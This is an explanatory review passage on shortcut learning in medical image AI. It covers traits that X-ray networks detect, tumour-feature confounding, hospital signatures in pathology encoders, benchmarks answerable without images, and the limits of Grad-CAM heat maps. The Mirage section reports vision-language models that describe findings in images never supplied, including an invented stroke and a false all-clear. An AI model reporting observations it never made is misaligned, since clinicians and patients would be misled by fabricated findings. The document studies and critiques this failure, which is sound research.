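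Most tests of medical classifiers group patients by facts the hospital recorded, such as age or sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this misses groups defined by unrecorded factors, including subtle differences in how the image was taken. It also argues that grouping by the network's internal representations is unlikely to reveal these differences, because training encourages a network to discard variation that doesn't help it predict the label.

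Subgroup results can also suggest a problem that isn't there. If the men in a test set have more treated pneumothoraces than the women, a network that relies on drains will look better for men, even if it handles the same kind of image identically for both sexes. One way to check this, described in *Slicing Through Bias*, is to compare the sexes again after making drains equally common in both. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes the same precaution more broadly by sampling the same mix of findings and labels for every demographic group.

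### Sex, age and other traits in chest X-rays

A patient's body also provides cues. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) measured how well networks could read various traits from a chest X-ray. The study used images of 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a Michigan hospital, along with two large public collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The table gives the AUC for each trait in each dataset that recorded it.

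| Trait | Michigan | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Age above about 60 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 0.91 | – | – |
| Pacemaker | 0.97 | – | – |
| Black or not | 0.66 | – | – |
| Medicaid insurance | – | 0.70 | – |
| Married | – | 0.65 | – |

The network probably predicted patients' insurance by estimating their age from the bones. Age alone predicted insurance with the same AUC as the network, 0.70.

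Jabbour and colleagues then tested whether a network would use these traits to make a diagnosis. They chose training images in which a trait matched the diagnosis perfectly. For example, every patient with heart failure was of one sex and every patient without it was of the other. In the test images, the trait and the diagnosis were unrelated. A network trained on images without this link had an AUC of 0.81 in the Michigan data, and training with the link lowered it to 0.66. In the public collections, where the diagnosis was pneumonia, the link lowered the AUC from 0.78 to 0.53 and from 0.82 to 0.63.

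These conditions are extreme because, as with the stars and moons, no training image contradicted the shortcut. The Michigan test set was also small, with 111 patients. Still, age, body mass index, race, insurance and marital status each caused a drop too.

The network trained on images in which pacemakers were correlated with heart failure, however, did no worse than its counterpart, although a pacemaker is one of the easiest traits to detect. Few patients had one, so the result is imprecise, but it is a reason not to assume that a network will use every trait it can detect.

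In a further experiment, Jabbour and colleagues blurred each image with one of two filters and tied the choice of filter to the diagnosis. This let them vary how visible the cue was without changing which patients were in the training set. The link significantly reduced diagnostic performance when a network could tell the filters apart with an AUC of 0.98 or 0.85, but reduced it much less when the AUC was 0.73.

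### Learning one disease before another

Jabbour and colleagues also proposed a remedy based on *transfer learning*, which reuses what a network has learned from one task in another. It has three steps:

1. Train the whole network to detect pneumonia, using patients among whom pneumonia has no link to the trait.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Train the last layer, which has about a thousand weights, to detect heart failure from the skewed images.

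The frozen layers supply the last one with features that help to detect pneumonia, such as fluid in the lungs. If few of these features reflect the patient's age, the last layer has little information for learning a shortcut based on age. On training data in which heart failure was associated with being over 63, the method raised the AUC from 0.66 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.77) to 0.84 (0.73 to 0.92). The intervals are wide, but the improvement was statistically significant when the two networks were compared on the same patients. The network's scores also correlated less with age.

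The method requires a second disease that shares visible signs with the first and has no strong link to the trait. Jabbour and colleagues tested the second requirement by linking pneumonia to the blur filter too. A weak link did little harm, but a strong one almost eliminated the method's advantage over ordinary training, unless the filters were hard to distinguish. They tested only one trait at a time, while a real dataset may be skewed in several ways at once.

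The approach doesn't require developers to know how skewed their heart failure data are. A hospital could also share a trained network when privacy rules prevent it from sharing the X-rays.

### Self-reported race

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) found that neural networks can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists can't reliably do. The paper uses patients' self-reported race and treats race as a social and political category, not a biological one. (Most later work cites the 2022 journal version, which lists Gichoya as first author.)

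On three large collections of chest X-rays, the networks recognised Black patients with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99. On collections from hospitals that had supplied no training images, the AUC was still 0.96 to 0.98. It was 0.91 for hand X-rays, 0.92 for neck X-rays and 0.84 for mammograms.

The network in Michigan reached only 0.66 on a similar task. It was trained on fewer than 1,000 patients, about 9% of them Black, while the smallest of these three collections had nearly 65,000 patients. A small study's failure to detect a trait from images is therefore weak evidence that the trait can't be detected.

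Banerjee and colleagues tested several explanations and found none that was sufficient:

- Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.55.
- Breast density predicted it with an AUC of 0.54, or 0.61 together with age.
- The patient's diagnoses predicted it with an AUC of at most 0.61.
- Removing information about bone density from the chest X-rays left the networks with an AUC of 0.94 or more.

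Networks also recognised race from cropped, blurred and noisy images, and no single region of the body accounted for the result. Developers therefore probably could not remove the cue by editing the images.

None of this shows that a network trained to find disease uses race. Banerjee and colleagues came closer to testing this by training a network to detect disease, freezing it, and training a new last layer to predict race from its features. The AUC was 0.86, so the features contained a good deal of information about race. The same test on a network trained to recognise individual patients gave an AUC of 0.83.

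But the new layer has its own weights, *v*, which it uses to predict race from *h*, the list of numbers that reaches the last layer. The last layer uses different weights, *w*, to turn *h* into a disease score, *s* = *w* · *h* (multiply each number by its weight and add up the results). If *w* · *v* = 0, moving *h* in the direction *v* changes the race prediction but not the disease score. So a network can carry information about race that doesn't affect its diagnosis, and a test based only on *v* can't show whether the diagnosis is affected.

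Researchers have to examine a model's diagnoses to find out whether they depend on a patient trait. They can change the link between the trait and the disease in the training data, as Jabbour and colleagues did, or compare the model's errors between groups of patients with similar disease.

Banerjee and colleagues are more concerned with oversight than with the ability to predict race, which they call "not the issue of importance". They argue that if a network used race to misdiagnose Black patients, a radiologist looking at the same X-rays would have no way to notice. That is true of a radiologist reading one image at a time, but a hospital that records race can compare the network's error rates across groups. They also note that the public regulatory documents of companies with approved devices in the United States did not include results for the relevant clinical and demographic groups.

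### Beer, refried beans and knee X-rays

Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling (2024) tested an absurdly extreme case by training networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, they used more than 25,000 images, all from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research project. ZME Science reports accuracies of 73% for beer and 63% for beans.

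These percentages are hard to judge without knowing how many patients abstained. If 73% of patients never drank beer, a program that always answered "no beer" would also be 73% accurate. If the groups were equal in size, both results would be clearly better than guessing.

Dartmouth Health, where the researchers work, says the predictions have no medical basis, but a network could still make them from ordinary correlations. Men may drink more beer than women and have larger knees, and people in some regions eat more refried beans. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. In a separate paper, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients and their outcomes differed considerably between clinical centres, so a network that recognises the centre could use it to help predict both.

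A person who knew a patient's age, sex and home town could probably also do better than chance at guessing whether he drinks beer, so *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) overstates its case when it argues that the task should have been impossible for a model with any real understanding. It would still be a mistake to conclude from the model's success that beer leaves a mark on the knee.

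Nobody would mistake the beer result for a discovery about knees. But if the networks had predicted which patients would develop chronic pain, with the same accuracy and from the same cues, the result would have looked like one. High accuracy establishes that something in the images is associated with the label, but not that the disease or diet caused that feature.

### Tumour features that occur together

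In all these examples the cue is something other than disease, such as a tube, ink or the patient's sex. A shortcut is harder to distinguish from real evidence when the cue is a feature of the disease.

Laboratory tests for mutations in a tumour help doctors choose a treatment. Many groups have trained networks to predict the results using only the microscope images of tumour slices that pathologists examine, which would be faster and cheaper than testing. In a 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues at the University of Warwick investigated what these networks detect. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

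The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* gives mutations in the BRAF gene as an example. These mutations often occur in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign that the cells have lost one of their ways of repairing DNA. A network might learn to recognise MSI and predict a BRAF mutation whenever MSI is present. Invented numbers for 1,000 tumours show how well this shortcut could work.

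| | BRAF mutation | No BRAF mutation |
|---|---|---|
| MSI | 75 | 75 |
| No MSI | 25 | 825 |

A network that detects MSI perfectly and nothing else would flag 75 of the 100 tumours with the mutation and 75 of the 900 without it. Its AUC for BRAF would be (0.75 + 0.917) / 2 = 0.83. However, it would give the same score to every tumour with MSI, and the same score to every tumour without it, so its AUC within each group would be 0.5.

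The Warwick team looked for this pattern by testing networks within groups of similar tumours, such as high-grade breast cancers only. Pathologists already assign the grade, which describes how abnormal a tumour looks under the microscope. The University of Warwick reports that accuracy fell substantially within these groups. It also reports that the networks were just over 80% accurate on some tasks, compared with about 75% for predictions from the grade alone.

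The small gap between 80% and 75% makes the networks look less impressive, but it doesn't prove that they relied on grade, because two predictors can have similar accuracy and make different mistakes. A better test is whether adding the network's score to the grade improves the prediction. Badgeley and colleagues ran a similar test and found that the hip X-ray added nothing to predictions made from the hospital's records.

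The drops in performance within subgroups are stronger evidence, but they also need some care to interpret. The Pathologist mentions that performance also declined when the team grouped patients by how many mutations their tumours had. A tumour with MSI accumulates mutations because it can't repair its DNA properly, so the number of mutations is partly a consequence of what the network is meant to predict. Comparing only tumours with similar numbers of mutations removes some of the real signal along with the confounding, and even a network that had learned the right biology could do worse.

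An earlier paper on breast cancer, *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning*, illustrates how relying on typical associations can mislead a network. Its networks seemed mainly to have learned links between tissue appearance and biomarkers that pathologists already knew. But they classified most patches of mucinous tumours, a rare type, as lacking hormone receptors, whereas other studies find that most of these tumours have them. The paper suggests that the training data may have contained too few mucinous tumours, and that variable staining may also have contributed. A patient whose doctor relied on such a prediction could miss out on hormone treatment.

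Whether a correlated feature is legitimate evidence depends first on how the output will be used. In the invented example, a doctor who prescribed a BRAF drug to everyone the network flagged would be wrong half the time and would miss a quarter of the patients who could benefit, so for her MSI is a shortcut. A laboratory that can afford only 150 genetic tests could use the same network to decide which tumours to test first. It would find 75 mutations, compared with about 15 if it chose tumours at random. MSI is useful evidence for this purpose because the genetic test still determines whether each tumour has the mutation.

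The link also has to hold for the patients on whom doctors will use the network, as Jabbour and colleagues point out about age. Older people really are more likely to get pneumonia, so a network that uses age may be more accurate at many hospitals. A biological link such as the one between MSI and BRAF is probably more stable than one that depends on how a hospital orders its scans, but it can still vary between populations and tumour types.

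Even a stable link may be of little help if the doctor already has the information, such as the patient's age, the grade reported by the pathologist, or the presence of a chest drain. The Warwick team accepts that its networks could help with triage and recommends comparing any new network with a simple baseline built from such clinical information before a hospital adopts it.

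## Pretrained models and models that combine images with text

Many developers now start from a *foundation model*, a large network that someone else has trained on a huge and varied collection of images. The model serves as an *encoder*, which turns each image into an *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers or more. For each disease, the developers then train only a small classifier on the embeddings instead of a whole network.

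In the earlier examples, a network learned to recognize the hospital because the hospital helped to predict the label. An encoder can also learn this without any labels. Encoders for microscope images mostly learn by self-supervised training, which uses no diagnoses. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* that these methods aim to capture any differences between images, and that stains and scanners produce many of them. Every classifier built on the encoder then receives information about these differences.

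Developers can't always correct a pretrained encoder. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) describes one whose owner returned embeddings for any X-ray outsiders submitted but did not release the network's weights.

### Hospital signatures in tissue images

Ten pathology encoders were the subject of a study by de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. The test images were 2,000 small patches of tissue from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection. They covered five types of cancer and five medical centres, each of which had supplied at least three of the types. For every patch, the team found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings and calculated

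robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre,

with both counts added up over all patches. Nine of the ten encoders scored below 1, so their embeddings grouped patches more by centre than by cancer. The exception, Virchow2, scored 1.2.

An encoder unaffected by the centre would have a finite index, not the infinite one de Jong and colleagues describe, because some neighbours would share a centre by chance. If all of its neighbours also had the same cancer type, the index for this collection would be about 4. Virchow2's index is still far below that.

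The team also trained simple classifiers on the embeddings. The table shows four of the encoders.

| Encoder | Robustness index | Accuracy for cancer type | Accuracy for medical centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 83.0% | 99.3% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 82.9% | 98.7% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 71.3% | 95.6% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 75.4% | 96.0% |

Identifying the organ is harder than identifying the centre. The patches showed regular tissue, and some may have contained too little to identify the organ, while a centre's stain colours every patch.

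The errors of one of the team's classifiers, which gave each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, are more worrying. If the centre made no difference, the neighbours that caused an error would come from the patch's own centre one time in five. With Phikon-v2, the closest of them did so more than 95% of the time, even though the collection deliberately included several cancers from each centre. A classifier that learns weights can ignore the centre when it doesn't help to predict the label, but one that relies on overall similarity can't. The same problem would affect a search tool that finds past cases resembling a new one.

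Kömen and colleagues extended this work to 20 encoders, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres with a benchmark called PathoROB. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of them work, reports that classifiers could identify the hospital from the embeddings with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a model labeled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue. Larger encoders trained on more diverse data did better, as did those trained on both images and text. Some of the researchers work for Aignostics, a company that uses the benchmark to promote its own encoder, although the data and code are public.

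*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tested whether errors on patches, which are small parts of a slide, average out over the whole slide. It trained slide classifiers on data with an increasingly strong link between hospital and diagnosis. Accuracy fell for most encoders as the link grew stronger. Two encoders trained with text, CONCH and KEEP, lost little accuracy on breast cancer slides even when the link was strong.

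Changes in stain and scanner alone may do less damage. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* (2026) varied both under controlled conditions for soft tissue tumours and found "encouraging robustness" in three encoders, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. One of them, Virchow, scored only 0.93 on de Jong's index. A low index therefore signals risk, but the harm also depends on how developers train the classifier on top of the encoder.

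### Patient traits in chest X-ray encoders

The work on self-reported race showed that a network can carry information about a trait without using it in a diagnosis. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured encoding and use separately. They used 230,697 X-rays from a Boston hospital, six encoders, 24 patient characteristics and ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. For each characteristic, they fitted a linear formula to predict the embedding from that characteristic, subtracted the prediction, and retrained the classifier on what remained. If the classifier had relied on the characteristic, its AUC should fall.

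| Characteristic | AUC for recognising it | Average fall in AUC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic to recognise but among the least useful. The strength of a characteristic's association with the finding in this hospital's data mattered more, and explained about half of the variation in the falls. The same encoder could therefore be harmless at one hospital and misleading at another where sex and disease are associated. Heart failure had the largest effect, but it is hardly a shortcut in the usual sense. It causes fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart, two of the ten findings, so subtracting it probably removed real evidence.

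The method removes only what a linear formula can capture, so a small neural network could still predict sex from the altered embeddings with an AUC of 0.97. Kim and colleagues repeated the test for five characteristics with a nonlinear method, and sex and race again mattered least.

They also removed heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and age together. This lowered the AUC by 0.026 but did not narrow the AUC gaps between the sexes or age groups. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, had more success with images from CheXpert. They erased the linear traces of age, sex and race together, then measured how often classifiers called patients with disease healthy. With the BiomedCLIP encoder, this error was originally 16.7 percentage points more common in patients under 40 than in the largest age group. Erasure reduced the gap to 5.4 points. With RAD-DINO, an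 encoder made for radiology, the gap shrank from 13.6 to 10.1 points. The AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.02.

Both results can be true. Suppose a classifier lowers the disease score of every young patient by the same amount. The AUC among young patients stays the same because their ranking does, but more of those who are ill fall below a fixed threshold. Kim and colleagues compared AUCs, while Askari and Golnari counted errors at fixed thresholds, so only the second study could have detected such a shift.

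Erasing the traces also put some patients at a disadvantage. With BiomedCLIP, patients aged 80 and over went from having slightly fewer missed diagnoses than the largest group to having slightly more. The averages come from only three training runs, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

### Questions that give away the answer

General-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini accept an image and a written question and produce a written answer. The text is a new source of cues. For example, the question "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" implies that there is a fracture. If a model can predict the answer from the question alone, training can lower the loss without the model learning to make much use of the image.

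In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested this by writing 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from brain scans to licence plates, and sending them to models without any image. According to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings* (2026), they tested 12 models. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, some in more than one setting.

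On average, the models answered as if they had an image more than 60% of the time. When they were also instructed to rely on the visual evidence, most models answered this way 90–100% of the time. GPT-5 classified the answers, counting any answer that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed doubt as an invented image. A brief, generic reply could therefore count, but many answers were very specific. For example, Gemini-3-Pro described a large stroke on the left side of a brain scan that did not exist.

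Asadi and colleagues also told Gemini-3-Pro that an image was attached, without attaching one, and asked for a diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. The answers leaned toward disease, with heart attacks and melanoma among the most common diagnoses. The prompt was misleading, but a failed upload could create the same situation in a hospital's software. Models can also give false reassurance, as when GPT-5 reported no acute abnormality on a chest X-ray that nobody had sent. The ordinary chat versions of these models detected missing images more often, except when the prompt mentioned an attachment.

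### Benchmark scores without images

The comparison of accuracy with and without images covered four of the models and six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. This ratio doesn't account for lucky guesses. On VQA-RAD, a medical benchmark that consisted of yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 70% of the time with images would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random.

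The percentages below for tests without images are calculated from the numbers of correct answers that Asadi and colleagues report for two medical benchmarks. Both benchmarks have five options per question, so guessing gives about 20%.

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | With images, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
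| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |

*Mirage* claims that in every case the accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. Gemini-3-Pro's results on MicroVQA contradict this, since it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. These figures come from a later step of the study and may reflect separate runs, but they make the claim look too strong.

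The last column shows the scores after Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without its image. This left 240 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions. GPT-5.1's score of 15.4% on them is below the rate for guessing, but the filter kept only questions that GPT-5.1 had got wrong without images, so it would score zero if it ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

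Their most striking result came from a small language model that can't process images. They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it outperformed the large commercial models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, though training on questions from the same source gave it an advantage over the radiologists. The result shows that the answers can largely be inferred from the wording of the questions and options, but the other models may not have found their answers that way.

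Benchmark designers try to remove questions that a model can answer from text alone by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. This check misses some of those questions, because GPT-5.1 scored lower under these instructions than when Asadi and colleagues left out the image without saying so. The researchers suggest that the model works in a different mode when it treats an image as present, though they did not examine its internal workings.

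There appear to be no comparable tests of models released since this study, so the rates of invented images may be out of date. The weakness in the benchmarks remains, because newer models are tested on the same questions.

### Removing and swapping images in medical quizzes

Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft had published similar tests about six months earlier in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025). They used multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Each question pairs a short case description with one or more images. They also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. The table gives accuracy with and without images for five of the six models. The sixth, DeepSeek-VL2, did poorly throughout.

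| Model | NEJM | JAMA | 175 questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% → 67.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% → 65.0% | 84.8% → 74.9% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% → 67.0% | 84.8% → 82.7% | 61.7% → 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% → 66.5% | 80.5% → 78.4% | 58.9% → 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% → 37.3% | 69.9% → 68.9% | 46.3% → 3.4% |

The small drops on JAMA are not alarming, because clinicians judged most of those questions answerable from the case description. A good doctor could also do well on them without the image. The 175 selected questions are a fairer test. With five options, guessing should give 20%, but four of the models scored between 33% and 38%. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually declined to answer, which is the right response to a missing image even though the benchmark counts it as wrong.

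Gu and colleagues found that GPT-5's accuracy without images depended partly on the answer options. When they replaced all four wrong options with options from other questions, its accuracy fell from 37.7% to 20%. Its advantage over guessing evidently came from the original options, which it may have memorised from the internet or which may follow patterns in how people write quizzes. With the image, the same change raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the new options were easier to rule out by looking.

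The drop from 66.3% to 37.7% suggests that GPT-5 used the images when it had them. Gu and colleagues provide more direct evidence with another test, in which they took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct, leaving the text unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. If GPT-5 had ignored the images, it would have kept its original answers. Since 83.3% of those were correct for the old images, at most 16.7% could have been correct for the new ones. GPT-5 must therefore have changed many of its answers because of the images, though not as many as it should have. Gu and colleagues instead take the falls as a sign that the models rely on memorised pairings of images and answers, though they acknowledge that some of the new images may also have been harder to read.

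If a model scores high on a benchmark without seeing the images, the benchmark is thus not a valid measure of image reading, but the score doesn't show how the model uses a real scan. In a hospital, the text would be a doctor's request, which may list the symptoms and name the suspected disease. Radiologists use this information too, and it is legitimate evidence. But if the model mostly repeats the doctor's suspicion, the doctor may mistake its answer for an independent second opinion, as can happen when a model responds to the ink a doctor has drawn around a suspicious mole. Quiz questions can't be used to measure how often this happens, because their text comes from question writers, not from doctors who are still unsure of the diagnosis.

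## Whether heat maps and other post hoc explanations reveal shortcuts

Removing or swapping an image shows whether a model uses it, but not which parts matter. Developers usually draw heat maps to find those parts. If the brightest spot falls on a metal token instead of the lungs, the map reveals the shortcut. But many shortcuts leave no such spot, and some kinds of heat map barely depend on the network they are meant to explain.

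### How Grad-CAM computes a heat map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a widely used way to draw heat maps. It starts from the last convolutional layer of a network, which produces a set of *feature maps*. Each feature map is a coarse grid that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. Grad-CAM then has four steps:

1. For each position in a feature map, calculate how much the score for the chosen diagnosis would change if the value there rose slightly. This is the gradient.
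2. Average the gradients over all positions to get one weight for the whole feature map.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results.
4. Replace negative totals with zero.

If *y* is the score, *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the value of feature map *k* at position (*i*, *j*), and *Z* is the number of positions, then

αₖ = (1/*Z*) × Σ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*), summed over all positions, and

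heat(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σ αₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)), summed over all feature maps.

Suppose a pneumonia detector has three feature maps on a 2 × 2 grid. The first responds to haze in the lung, the second to a hospital's metal token and the third to clear lung. Their weights are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.4.

| Position | Haze | Token | Clear lung | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 0 | 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
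| Top right | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Bottom left | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0 | 2 | −0.6 | 0 |

The heat map is brightest at the top right, where the token is, so Grad-CAM reveals the shortcut in this case. Grad-CAM's last step removes the evidence from clear lung, because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show only evidence for the chosen diagnosis. The same step would also remove a shortcut that lowers the pneumonia score, such as a mark found mostly on X-rays of healthy outpatients. To see that mark, a developer would have to draw a second map for the absence of pneumonia.

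Real grids have more squares but are still coarse. In two of the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 × 14, so on an X-ray 40 centimetres wide, each square would be nearly 3 centimetres wide. Software usually stretches and smooths the grid to fit the image, which makes the map look more precise than it is.

### Cues that a heat map hides

Selvaraju and colleagues claim that Grad-CAM helps identify bias in a dataset. It can when the cue occupies its own part of the image, like the token in the corner, but small changes to that example produce a misleading map.

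Suppose the token lies at the bottom left, on top of the haze. That square now has a value of 2.6 and the others have zero. The map looks as though the network has found the pneumonia, although only 0.6 of the 2.6 comes from the haze. Something similar could happen with a chest drain, which often lies next to the collapsed lung it treats, or with a network that predicts a BRAF mutation from signs of MSI in the same tumour. A heat map centred on the right place is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the right sign.

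Suppose the cue is a tint that the scanner gives the whole image, so the second feature map has a value of 4 everywhere. This adds 2.0 to every square, and the totals become 1.2, 2.0, 2.6 and 1.4. The tint contributes more than the haze at every position, yet the brightest square is still the one with the most haze. The photoacoustic devices in Bender's study left this kind of cue, since a tiny patch of the image was enough to identify the device.

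Even when a heat map highlights the correct location, it may not show which feature the network used there. If it highlights the outline of the heart, the network may be using the heart's size, its position or the brightness of the film around it. The problem is worse for moles, where colour, texture and pigment patterns overlap.

### Randomising the network

A heat map should at least change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps from several methods do. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting with the last. After each replacement, they redrew the heat map and measured its similarity to the original.

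A second test used a new network, trained on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels. The network did no better than chance on new images. If its heat maps still looked like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps could not be showing what the correctly trained network had learned about how images relate to labels.

Grad-CAM passed both tests, as did plain gradient maps, which show how a slight change to each pixel would affect the score. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works back through the layers, failed. Its maps barely changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any training. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by Guided Backprop, also failed. Yet Selvaraju and colleagues had found that it helped untrained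 people distinguish a stronger network from a weaker one, so a map that seems useful may not depend on what the network has learned.

Some maps changed in ways that people might not notice. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map from Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as the image gradually appears from a blank one. But many of the map's values had changed sign, and their correlation with the original map had fallen to zero.

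*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that these results depend on the test images. If an image contains only one object, a reasonable map will highlight it whatever the network has learned. When the images contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backprop highlighted the correct object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. The original test may therefore have underrated Guided Backprop.

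*RoentMod* (2025), which presents a tool for editing chest X-rays, cites the randomisation results as a concern about heat maps in general. This concern is too broad, since Grad-CAM passed. But passing shows only that a heat map depends on the model's weights. The heat map in the pneumonia example depends on all three weights and can still mislead.

### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines

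Another way to check heat maps is to compare them with what doctors see. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, and three others outlined the same findings to provide a human benchmark. Seven methods then produced heat maps for networks trained to detect these findings. The measure of agreement was

overlap = area inside both outlines / area inside at least one of them.

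A heat map that covers a whole tumour but is four times its size has an overlap of 0.25. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the first two radiologists' outlines was on average 24% lower than the human benchmark (confidence interval 18% to 30%), and 76% lower for lung lesions. Findings that were small or had complicated shapes were the hardest. Grad-CAM did better than the human benchmark on two findings, including consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

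The networks detected support devices, a category that includes chest drains, with an AUC of 0.97, yet the brightest point of the heat map fell on a device in only 36% of the images that contained one. The networks probably relied heavily on the devices themselves, though they may have used other signs too. A developer who sees no bright spot on the drain in a pneumothorax image therefore can't conclude that the network isn't using the drain.

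Low overlap between a heat map and radiologists' outlines doesn't necessarily mean the heat map is wrong. If a network uses a token in the corner of the image, an accurate map will highlight the corner and overlap with none of the outlines. Low overlap can therefore result from either a poor explanation or a poor network.

*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* tests heat maps without outlines. It keeps the parts of an image that a heat map ranks highest and measures how well the network can still classify the image. On chest X-rays, Grad-CAM scored 0.594, compared with 0.683 for keeping random parts and 0.735 for the best method, Guided Integrated Gradients. The paper advises caution with this test because Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused than the scores suggest, but the randomisation tests give good reason not to trust a map because of its appearance. However,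 random pixels may preserve a rough impression of the whole image, which would make them harder to beat, so it is unclear how much the low score counts against Grad-CAM.

### Planting artefacts in the training data

A more direct test is to give a network a known shortcut and see whether an explanation reveals it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag "MGH" marked images of children who had not reached puberty.

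To confirm that a network used the artefact, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes. They called a network *spurious* if more than 85% of these images switched to the class linked to the artefact, and *normal* if, whichever artefact they added, fewer than 10% switched.

Adebayo and colleagues tested three families of explanation:

- *Heat maps.* They used four methods, including Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients, but not Grad-CAM.
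- *Concept activation.* The user supplies examples of a concept, such as the tag, and the method measures how strongly the prediction depends on it.
- *Training point ranking.* This lists the training images that most influenced the network's output for a given image.

When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images that contained it, the heat maps highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, the maps' similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag was 0.65 to 0.67 for three methods and 0.81 for Guided Backprop. Values above 0.75 indicate high similarity, and two random images score well below 0.1. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

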